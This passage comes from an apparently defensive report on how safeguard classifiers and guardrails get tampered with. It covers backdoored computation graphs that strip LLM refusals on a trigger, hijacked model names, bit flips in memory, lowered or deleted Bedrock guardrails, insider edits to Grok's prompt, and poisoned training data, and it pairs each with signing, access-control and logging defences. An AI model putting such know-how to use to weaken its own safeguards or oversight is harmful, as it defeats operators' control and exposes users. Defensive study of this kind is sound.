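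The researchers write that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, this is true only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. With those runs included, the model scored 36.5% on the terminal tasks after reinforcement learning, compared with 40.9% originally, and 47.3% on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 54.3%.

A malware scan wouldn't find this kind of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model has learned a conditional instruction and contains no malicious code.

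### Adding a rule to the computation graph

Some file formats, such as ONNX, store the computation graph along with the weights so that different software can run the same model. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to this graph without changing any weights. The company calls the technique ShadowLogic.

Its first target was ResNet, a common image classifier. The researchers added a branch to the graph that checks for pure red pixels and greatly raises the score of one class if any are present. They tested ten pictures, including dogs, a hammer and a geyser. When they added a red square to each, the altered model labelled all ten "tench", a kind of fish, while the original model still labelled them correctly.

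A second version reacted to the model's answer instead of a mark on the picture. It changed "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" and left other labels alone. A similar rule in a safeguard classifier could change "unsafe" to "safe" whenever the input contains a trigger. HiddenLayer didn't attempt this, but the ResNet demonstration is the closest one here because the attack changed a classifier's label.

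In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the technique to remove refusals from two small LLMs, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to find the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, much as Huang and colleagues did for Llama Guard 4. The altered graph shifts the activations along this direction when a prompt contains the trigger.

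Before the change, both models refused every harmful test prompt. Afterwards, with the trigger, the attack succeeded on 62% of the prompts for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. The altered models took only 1.2% longer to answer, or about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond answer.

HiddenLayer writes that these backdoors persist when a developer fine-tunes the model. In the paper, Schulz and colleagues say only that persistence is plausible, because a similar backdoor survived in a network that identifies people. They didn't fine-tune their altered LLMs. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded classifier shouldn't rely on that to remove a backdoor from the graph.

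The attack also defeats any check that covers only the weights, including the comparison that exposes Lazarus. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the full graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases, and automatically comparing the graph with a stored copy at each new deployment. A product that loads its classifier without a saved graph isn't exposed to this version of the attack, but an attacker could instead alter the program code that determines the classifier's operations.

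Some publishers ship their own code with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that is hidden entirely in such code and steals secrets from a developer's fine-tuning data. Code with the same access to a safeguard classifier could also change its labels. Where possible, it is safer to load a model with a well-known library and refuse the publisher's code.

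### A different model under the same name

If a product will automatically download a replacement file, an attacker doesn't have to alter the original. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register a publisher's name after its owner had deleted the account. The new owner could then upload a different model to the old address.

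What users notice depends on what happened to the original model. If the publisher deleted it along with the account, downloads fail until the attacker uploads a replacement. If the publisher first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. When the attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirection stops, and products that use that address receive the attacker's model without interruption.

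Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, the researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model with a hidden program, which gave them remote access to the machine running the model. They then removed the program. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

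Their program took control of a machine and didn't alter any labels. A replacement classifier that only mislabels requests containing a trigger would be harder to detect, because it would make no network connections for a security team to notice.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose publishers no longer exist and stopped customers from deploying them through Vertex AI. Developers can protect themselves by requesting a model by its commit, the code that the hub assigns to each saved version. An attacker's replacement would have a different commit, so the download would fail. Unit 42 also recommends checking important models and then copying them to storage the developer controls. The product should block requests while its classifier is missing, or a failed download will leave it unprotected.

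### Errors in memory

A classifier can also change after it has loaded from intact files. *GPUHammer* (2025), a University of Toronto paper, describes an attack on models in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. The attack accessed certain rows of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, five bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the experiments, a single flip reduced image classifiers' accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

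The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics card as the victim, which is possible when customers share hardware. The attack made the classifiers useless, but the attacker couldn't control which labels they produced. The same damage to Llama Guard would probably make it write nonsense. An operator who blocks every request that gets no clear label would then block nearly everything, which is disruptive but not dangerous. Operators who share graphics cards with strangers should turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but slows the card somewhat.

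### How signing works

A digital signature lets a developer check that a model's files are the ones its publisher approved. The process has several steps:

1. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file. The SHA-256 method, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
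2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. The list should include the tokenizer, the template and the code as well as the weights.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and makes the matching public key available.
4. After downloading the model, the developer computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The check should reject extra files and accept only the expected signer.
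5. The product repeats the check each time it loads the model, because someone may have changed the stored copy.
6. The publisher records each signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. If a thief signs a model with a stolen key, the publisher can spot the entry, as long as developers reject signatures that aren't in the log.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. The specification puts the manifest and the signature in one small file that accompanies the model. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that links each signature to the signer's online account and records it in a public log. OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, and NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year.

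If a classifier's publisher doesn't sign it, the developer can test a copy, make a manifest of its files and sign the manifest. The signature will reveal any later change to those files, but it proves nothing about where the model came from.

### What the signature catches

Suppose a company downloads a signed safeguard classifier, checks it and stores it on a server. The product checks the signature again each time it loads the classifier. This is how the check would respond to different attacks:

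| What the attacker does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Edits seven neurons in the stored weight file | Fails at the next load |
| Adds a branch to the stored graph | Fails if the manifest covers the graph |
| Uploads another model under the publisher's old name | Fails if the company accepts only the original publisher's signature |
| Poisons the training data before the publisher signs | Passes |
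| Flips bits in memory after loading | Passes |

An attacker who alters the classifier's files after they are signed can't hide the change by writing a new manifest, because they would need the publisher's private key to sign it. But an attacker who can also change the product's code could remove the signature check. People who can replace the classifier's files should therefore not be able to edit the code that verifies them.

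In the fourth case, the signature is genuine. The publisher signed the files they meant to release, not knowing that they contained a backdoor. Signing is still useful once someone discovers the poisoning, because every company can use the hash to check whether it has the affected version.

An intruder who gets into the publisher's systems before the files are signed gets the same result. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its software repositories after hackers planted malware that steals passwords and other credentials. The incident involved software, not models, but it shows that attackers can get into a large publisher's official repositories. A publisher that automatically signs whatever is in its repositories will sign the attacker's changes too.

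The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends that security-critical tasks require at least two administrators. If a company applied this rule to signing, an attacker with one stolen account could not approve a release. The forum also recommends backups that allow quick recovery after tampering. Before restoring a backup, a company could check it against its signed manifest to confirm that the files have not been altered.

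Signing becomes harder when companies modify a model. Zeng and colleagues note that people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model downloaded from a public hub. Each change alters the weight file, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new version has to sign it, and their signature shows only that they approved the result. To avoid relying on a stranger, a developer can check the original classifier's signature, compress the classifier themselves, and sign the new files with their own key.

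### When the operator is the attacker

Signatures protect a company that wants its classifier to work, but they can't stop a company or individual who runs the whole product from removing the classifier. Someone who hosts an open LLM with Llama Guard on their own computer can delete the classifier or ignore its answers without poisoning anything. They can also turn off the signature check, since it runs on the same computer.

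Special hardware could make this somewhat harder. Schulz and colleagues describe InferONNX, which runs models inside a protected area of an Intel processor. Some hardware of this kind also lets an outsider verify which program it has loaded. But an operator who has the LLM's weights can run a second copy elsewhere without a classifier. So a developer who needs the classifier to stay in place has to keep the LLM's weights private and host the model, as Anthropic does with Claude.

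## Weakening a deployed classifier through its settings or from inside the company

Many companies rent a classifier from a cloud provider and control it through account settings. Anyone who can change those settings can weaken the classifier without changing its weights. A signature on the model doesn't cover the settings, so it can't reveal this kind of tampering.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works this way. Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for building products on LLMs from Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and other developers. A guardrail is a saved set of filters that checks the LLM's inputs and outputs. The customer can set filters for harmful content, off-limits topics, banned words and personal data.

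### How a threshold setting moves both error rates

The content filters cover six categories, including hate, insults and violence. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the classifier rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high, and the customer picks a filter strength for each category. The names can mislead, because a low strength blocks only texts rated harmful with high confidence.

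Take the earlier product that receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Suppose that its classifier sorts them like this:

| Confidence that the request is harmful | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 500 |
| Medium | 200 | 1,500 |
| Low | 60 | 8,000 |
| None | 40 | 989,000 |

At medium strength, the filter blocks the first two rows. The other 100 harmful requests pass, a false negative rate of 10%, and the filter blocks 2,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 0.2%. The other strengths give these results:

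| Filter strength | Confidence levels blocked | False negative rate | False positive rate | Total blocks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High, medium and low | 4% | 1.0% | 10,960 |
| Medium | High and medium | 10% | 0.2% | 2,900 |
| Low | High | 30% | 0.05% | 1,200 |
| None | None | 100% | 0% | 0 |

An attacker who lowers the classifier's strength setting from high to low lets 300 harmful requests through each day instead of 40. Nobody complains, because ordinary users run into fewer blocks. But total blocks fall by 89%, so an operator tracking that total will notice immediately. Removing one refused topic is much harder to notice. If that topic accounted for 20 blocks a day, the total would drop by about 0.2%.

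An attacker who wants the classifier to over-block can move the setting the other way. Changing it from low to high blocks 9,500 more harmless requests a day.

### Who can edit or delete a guardrail

AWS customers control access by giving permissions to roles, which people and programs then use. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one set of permissions for creating, updating and deleting guardrails, and another for calling an LLM and applying a guardrail to the text. A finished product normally needs only the second set.

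The sample rule on that page for applying a guardrail covers a single guardrail, but the one for editing covers every guardrail in the account. If a company copies the editing rule unchanged, the team behind one product can weaken the filters on all the others.

Versioning gives a guardrail some protection against tampering. Edits to a guardrail change its working draft, so they directly affect any product that runs on the draft. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* recommends saving a snapshot of the draft as a numbered version and having the product use that. Later edits to the draft shouldn't then affect the product. An attacker would have to save a weaker version and get the product to use it, which may require access to the product's code or configuration.

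Versions don't help if the attacker can delete the guardrail, because deleting it also deletes every version (AWS, *Delete your guardrail*). If the guardrail is deleted, the product should block requests, as it should when a classifier fails to download.

### What XM Cyber found, and whether anyone has done it

In March 2026, the security company XM Cyber described eight ways to attack a Bedrock customer through accounts with excessive permissions, one of which targets guardrails. Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the company, wrote in The Hacker News that an attacker with permission to update a guardrail can lower its thresholds or remove topic restrictions, and one with the delete permission can remove the guardrail entirely.

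Bedrock's permissions work as AWS intended, and the attack depends on a customer giving them to an account that doesn't need them. Shparaga doesn't discuss versions, so the update attack may be harder against a product tied to a numbered version than his description suggests.

XM Cyber doesn't report a real attack on a guardrail, and no public account appears to document one. In *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, Nuth (2026) lists guardrail removal among the things attackers do on Bedrock and writes that they then use the unrestricted models for fraud, social engineering or adult content services. But Nuth works in marketing for the security company Tenable, and he names no victim or incident.

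The real intrusion that Nuth describes in detail took place in November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026) reported it for the security company Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The attacker found credentials in a publicly accessible storage folder, gained full administrator rights, and ran several LLMs at the victim's expense. Nuth says the attacker checked that the victim wasn't logging model calls. Nuth doesn't mention any change to a guardrail, though an administrator could certainly have made one.

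AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a catalogue entry on the abuse of Bedrock with stolen access, also lists calls to models as the only actions to look for. A plausible reason is that a thief who calls an LLM directly can leave the guardrail out of the request, unless the company has made it mandatory. As more companies make guardrails mandatory, attackers will have more reason to tamper with the settings.

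### Making a guardrail mandatory

In March 2025, AWS gave customers a way to close this gap. Its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025), describes a condition that customers can add to a role's permissions. Bedrock then rejects the role's requests unless they use the specified guardrail.

A customer can also write a looser rule that requires a guardrail without specifying which one. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* includes a sample of such a rule and explains that it is general so that it can cover a large group of accounts, with stricter rules in particular accounts. By itself, the general rule would accept a guardrail that blocks almost nothing. Parizer and Peleg (2026), in *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, warn about overly permissive guardrail policies and advise companies to require specific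 guardrails in production.

AWS made organisation-wide enforcement generally available in April 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). Large companies often have many AWS accounts under one management account. An administrator of that management account can now choose a guardrail that Bedrock applies to every model call in the other accounts. The administrator has to select a numbered version, which the other accounts can't modify.

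If a product also has its own guardrail, Bedrock applies both, using the stricter setting where they overlap. An intruder in the product's account could therefore weaken its filters only down to the company's minimum. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) adds that, by default, Bedrock blocks the deletion of a guardrail while an enforcement setting depends on it.

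The protection has several gaps that an administrator needs to check:

- **Regions.** AWS runs Bedrock separately in different parts of the world. The administrator has to create the guardrail in every region where it should apply.
- **Excluded models.** The administrator can exempt particular LLMs, so someone should review that list.
- **Tags.** An application can tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should check. If the company honours those tags, whoever controls the application can leave harmful text untagged. AWS advises ignoring tags to prevent this, but the sample policy printed with that advice honours them.
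- **LLMs outside Bedrock.** A customer can use a guardrail to check text for an LLM hosted elsewhere. The enforcement covers only calls to models through Bedrock, so in this case the product's own code has to send the text for checking and act on the result.

Central control also makes the management account a more valuable target, since someone who can edit the policy there can weaken every product at once. They can also shut the products down. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier makes all Bedrock calls fail in the accounts the policy covers. AWS recommends trying a policy on a few accounts first and, after each change, checking which policy is in force in a representative sample of accounts.

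### Separating the people who build from the people who edit

A company can limit who can make such changes by following the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Developers need permission to call the LLM and apply a guardrail, but rarely to edit the guardrail that protects the live product. They can experiment with a copy in a test account.

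AWS suggests that even the operators who manage guardrails should change them only through an authorised pipeline, an automated process that applies changes from stored configuration files. Each change then leaves a record, and the company can require a second person to approve it before the pipeline runs. An attacker who steals one operator's password can then propose a weaker filter but can't put it into effect. The company also has to protect the pipeline itself, because the pipeline's role still has permission to edit the guardrails.

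A company might let one operator raise a filter's strength alone during an attack but always require a second person to lower it. Bedrock uses a single permission for both changes, so the company would have to build this rule into the pipeline. A mistaken increase would cause some hours of extra blocking, which users will report.

Permissions also accumulate as people change jobs and products change. AWS recommends reviewing them periodically to find ones that nobody uses, though it cautions that a few, such as those for emergencies, are rarely used but still necessary.

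### Alerts when someone changes a guardrail

Even if few people can edit a guardrail, a company needs to know when one changes. In June 2026, Elastic, which makes software for searching security logs, created a rule to detect such changes. The rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026), searches AWS's log of account activity every five minutes. It raises an alert if someone has updated or deleted a guardrail, or has replaced or deleted the setting that makes one mandatory.

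Despite its name, the rule triggers on any successful update, including one that makes the filter stricter, so a person has to compare the old and new settings. Elastic advises them to look for an approved change request, check that the account was authorised to make the change, and see which protections the update removed. If nobody approved the change, they should restore the old settings and disable the access key.

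The rule also doesn't search for newly created guardrails or versions, even though Elastic's description mentions weakened versions. A new guardrail or version has no effect on a product until the product uses it, and saving a weaker version usually requires an update first, which would trigger the alert. But if the draft is already weak, perhaps because a developer was testing something, there may be no update to detect. Companies that rely on versions could add creation events to their own copy of the rule.

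False alarms are likely wherever engineers often adjust their filters. Elastic suggests exempting the accounts that routinely make these changes, but those are the accounts an attacker would most like to steal. It would be safer to keep the alert and have software match each change to an approved request, so that people see only the changes that have no match.

Another Elastic rule, *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, should cause fewer false alarms. It raises an alert when someone uses a type of key meant for calling models to delete a guardrail or turn off logging, which a legitimate program has little reason to do. AWS's own detection service can also report unusual removal of guardrails, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, but that description does not mention lowered thresholds.

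The faster someone responds to an alert, the more it helps. In the worked example, lowering the filter strength from high to low lets through 260 more harmful requests a day, or about 11 an hour. If an operator restores the setting within an hour, the damage is probably small. After a month, about 7,800 extra harmful requests would have passed. An attacker with requests prepared in advance could send far more than 11 in the first hour, so the operator should also review the requests that passed while the filter was weak.

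That review requires a record of prompts and answers, which Bedrock doesn't keep unless the customer turns logging on. Another of XM Cyber's eight attacks deletes these records or redirects new ones to the attacker. AWS recommends collecting security data in a separate central account, where an intruder in the product's account would have more trouble erasing it.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

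These controls work best against outsiders and people who don't need to edit the classifier. An insider may have permission to edit it, or know how to get around the review. In 2025, xAI acknowledged two unauthorised changes to its chatbot Grok, both to the system prompt (the operator's instructions) rather than to a safeguard classifier.

In February, users noticed that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

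The second change took effect early on May 14, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but it acknowledged that the person had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

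xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and The Decoder reported that it planned a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

An attacker could change the instructions of a prompted classifier in the same way, for example by adding a sentence that tells it to treat a certain subject as safe. This would probably take longer to discover than the changes at xAI, because Grok gave strange answers in public, whereas a weakened classifier shows few outward signs. Publishing the instructions would let outsiders spot changes, but it could also help people who write jailbreaks. A company that wants to keep the instructions private could send each change to an independent reviewer instead.

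The May incident also shows that a review process isn't enough if the system accepts unreviewed changes. The software that deploys a prompt or a threshold should reject any change without a recorded approval, and the person requesting the change shouldn't be able to turn that check off.

### An intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said that its commercial products were unaffected and that some reports had exaggerated the damage.

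The ByteDance case is evidence that a junior employee can have enough access to interfere with training. It didn't concern a safeguard classifier, and the company described disruption to a project, not a hidden flaw in a finished model. Someone with similar access to a classifier's training could do more lasting harm with a small change to the data or labels. In Lelle's experiments, an attacker needed only 25 poisoned examples to get every test injection past a detector.

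### Two-person approval at Anthropic

Anthropic described its protections against insiders in May 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. They were among more than 100 security controls meant mainly to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

An employee who needs access to the weights has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

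Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code in repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Employees must cryptographically sign every change, which ties it to the key of the person who submitted it. Specific teams are responsible for the most important parts, and some changes need additional reviews. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent protections, including code review by several people and measures against insider threats.

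These controls would make some kinds of classifier tampering harder. For instance, an attacker who wanted to alter the code that acts on a classifier's score might have to get a signed change past a reviewer. But requiring approval for access to weights doesn't mean requiring it for lowering a threshold. Anthropic doesn't say in the report whether one person can change its classifiers' thresholds, policy or training data.

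Two-person approval works better for some changes than for others. A reviewer can see immediately that a filter's strength has gone from high to low, but is unlikely to spot 25 mislabelled prompts among thousands of examples, so developers also need to restrict who can write to the training data. Requiring a second person's approval adds little protection if that person approves whatever a trusted colleague sends.

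### Which insiders the standard left out

The ASL-3 standard covered "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic distinguishes the two by access, not skill. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them, and a basic insider as someone who neither has nor can request such access.

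On May 14, 2025, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to this part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. According to the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2023), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working under pressure from a government.

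For a safeguard classifier, the definition covers each kind of insider only partly. Someone who fine-tunes a classifier from a Claude model probably needs to use a system that processes weights, which would make them a sophisticated insider, and the standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Someone who only edits a threshold might count as a basic insider, but the standard measures protection against the theft of weights, which editing a threshold doesn't involve.

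Anthropic's security programme extended beyond the standard, however, and in the May announcement the company wrote that it would continue to improve its protections against more sophisticated insider threats. In October 2024 it had also published plans, which it described as non-binding, for a structured insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks, and security reviews of infrastructure changes.

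### What developers have committed to since

The 2025 exclusion may not describe the current rules, because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. None of the log's summaries after May 2025 mentions insiders. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps with detailed goals, and Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its deployed models. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect on May 26, 2026.

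Anthropic also expanded how employees can report possible violations of the policy, and added a way to ask informal questions. This could help against insiders, since a colleague may notice an odd change that the access controls allowed, but only if staff know which changes to a classifier are normal.

Other developers' public commitments also focus more on theft than on tampering. For example, the security measures in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aim mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. xAI's promises after the May 2025 incident are more relevant to classifiers because they concern unauthorised changes to a running product, but they cover Grok's prompt rather than a classifier.

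A company that runs a safeguard classifier could apply the same two-person rule to its policy, thresholds, training data and releases. AI agents that write classifier code and training data also have write access, so the company should limit their permissions and review their changes as it would an employee's.

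## Tracing training data to its source: government guidance and law

Limiting who can edit a classifier's training data doesn't help if the data was poisoned before it arrived. The developer also needs provenance, a record of where each example came from and what anyone has done to it since. With that record, the developer can decide how far to trust a source before training, and find its examples again if something goes wrong.

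In May 2025, six government agencies published advice on tracing training data to its source: the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary, and in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agencies only encourage government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

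### What the agencies recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, bases its threat model on the fact that a model learns its decision rules from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the rules. An attacker can poison data before an organisation collects it or alter it afterwards. An organisation can also inherit the effects of poisoning by using a base model that someone else trained on bad data.

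The agencies recommend ten practices, and these matter most for poisoning:

- Use data from trusted, authoritative sources where possible.
- Log the origin of the data and its path through the system, in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
- Compute hashes of the data, and check them after storing or moving it.
- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign that change.
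- Sort data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
- Store data securely, and save each edited example as a new entry with the change documented.

If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. They also want organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as any other training data, and to retest the model each time they add feedback.

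A common way to build a log that nobody can quietly edit is to chain the hashes. The hash of entry *n* covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the insider can't reach. The log can hold hashes of the examples instead of their text, which lets the company delete personal data later without changing the log.

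Access control is simplest if the people who supply data can't write to the training set. Annotators can submit labels to a queue, and a separate program with its own account can check each batch, log it and add it to the set.

Two of the agencies' other suggestions work poorly against backdoors. They write that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from changing inputs, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. But Lelle's poisoned detector scored exactly as well as the clean one on ordinary prompts, so there was no change to notice. They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments and sometimes strengthened the poison's effect in Clarke and colleagues'.

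### Buying a lapsed domain

The agencies' best-documented example comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, and users download the images themselves.

Some of those addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address. The publisher saw the original picture when compiling the list, but everyone who downloads the dataset after the swap gets the replacement. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

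"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset studied. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01% to 0.61% in the paper's table, but from 0.02% to 0.79% in its text. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because collecting its list of images had taken almost a year.

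To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and they answered each with an error message. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

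One of their experiments targeted a safety classifier, the filter that blocks sexual images in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter uses a model called CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, and blocks the image if those numbers are too close to those for any forbidden concept. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures. For each one, they found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M whose captions were marked "unsafe" and whose images were hosted on domains for sale. On their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with the harmless picture, then trained a CLIP model on the result.

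The filter then blocked nine of the ten harmless pictures. Each attack had changed about 0.00025% of the dataset, but not the captions or the filter's own list of concepts. The filter over-blocked because its base model was poisoned, and this affected only the chosen pictures. The researchers didn't test whether the same method could get a forbidden picture past the filter.

### What a stored hash costs

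Users can detect a swapped picture by checking its hash. The publisher computes a hash of each picture while compiling the list and includes it in the dataset. The user's download program then hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the publisher's.

Checking images against their original hashes also rejects those that websites have innocently resized, cropped or re-encoded. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded a dataset of 3.3 million images that they had a copy of from 2018. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, 62% of those still online, with no sign that any were malicious. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep most of those images, but attackers know how to make a poisoned image with a matching perceptual hash.

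This problem hardly affects a text classifier, because its developer can keep a copy of the data. At 2,000 characters a record, HaloGuard's 1.26 million records would take up about 2.5 gigabytes. Once the developer has saved and hashed that copy, they no longer depend on the original websites. The problem remains for classifiers that read images, such as Llama Guard 4, if their developers train on lists of web addresses.

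Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack that does affect text. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a known schedule, so an attacker can make a bad edit just before Wikipedia copies an article, and the copy will keep the edit even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, if Wikipedia didn't block them for making so many. They suggested waiting before finalising each copy, because editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

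A company that retrains on user reports can hold new reports for a few days, which gives it time to notice that an account is fake before training the classifier on that account's reports.

### Records for each source

The training data for a safeguard classifier usually comes from several of the sources below. A useful record is detailed enough to separate one supplier's examples from the others'.

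| Source | What to record | What the developer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Publisher, version, download date, file hash, and each example's original source | Check whether a poisoning reported later affects their copy, and retrain without that dataset |
| User reports | A code for the account, the account's age, the date, and the reviewer's decision | Cap the reports from each account, and drop accounts that act together |
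| Collected jailbreaks | Who submitted or posted it, where and when, the original text, and a link to every variant | Quarantine it until someone has checked it, and remove all its variants at once |
| Contractors' labels | Annotator, firm, time, version of the policy, and any second opinion | Recheck or discard one annotator's work |
| Synthetic examples | Model, version, instructions, and any text it worked from | Replace one generator's examples with another's |

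Public datasets often include other public datasets, so recording only the last publisher may hide the original source. Recording the version also matters because a publisher can change a dataset's files without changing its name.

Recording the policy version with each label helps to separate attacks from honest work. An annotator who labelled a biology question "unsafe" in May may have been right under the rules at the time. Without that record, the label looks the same as one that somebody flipped on purpose.

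Having a second annotator relabel a random sample can miss deliberate mislabeling. Suppose an annotator labels 2,000 prompts and deliberately mislabels 25, the number that gave Lelle's detector a reliable backdoor. If a colleague relabels a random 5% of the prompts, there is a 28% chance (0.95^25) that the sample includes none of the 25. Even if it includes one or two, they look like ordinary mistakes. It would be better to relabel every prompt that the annotator marked "safe" but the current classifier scores as harmful.

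A cap should limit the number of examples from each source, not their share of the dataset. In a dataset the size of HaloGuard's, a 1% cap would allow 12,600 examples from one source. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that is probably far too many. A low cap suits user reports and jailbreaks, which come from many people, but the work of a contractor who supplies a quarter of the data needs closer checking instead.

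In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including four of the six behind the 2025 advice, backed a guide to AI supply chains, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It recommends quarantining outside data on an isolated system, scanning it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and moving it only once it has passed. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the quarantine advice was one of the main additions to an earlier Australian version.

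With records by source, the developer can also train extra classifiers, each leaving out one source, and compare them with the full version on the same traffic. If leaving out one forum's jailbreaks greatly changes the scores for an unrelated subject, someone should read those jailbreaks. Five sources require five extra training runs, which is practical if each lasts 30 to 40 minutes, as in Anthropic's test of rapid response.

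### Tracing a bad batch

Suppose a company retrains its classifier every month. After the June update, law students complain that it blocks their questions. Staff test the May and June versions on the same 200 harmless questions about law. The May version blocks three of them, and the June version blocks 180.

The log lists 3,400 examples that the company added between the two versions: 3,000 variants of 900 collected jailbreaks, and 400 user reports. An analyst searches them for legal questions labelled "unsafe" and finds 63. Sixty of these are variants of 18 jailbreaks, and all 18 came from three accounts on one forum.

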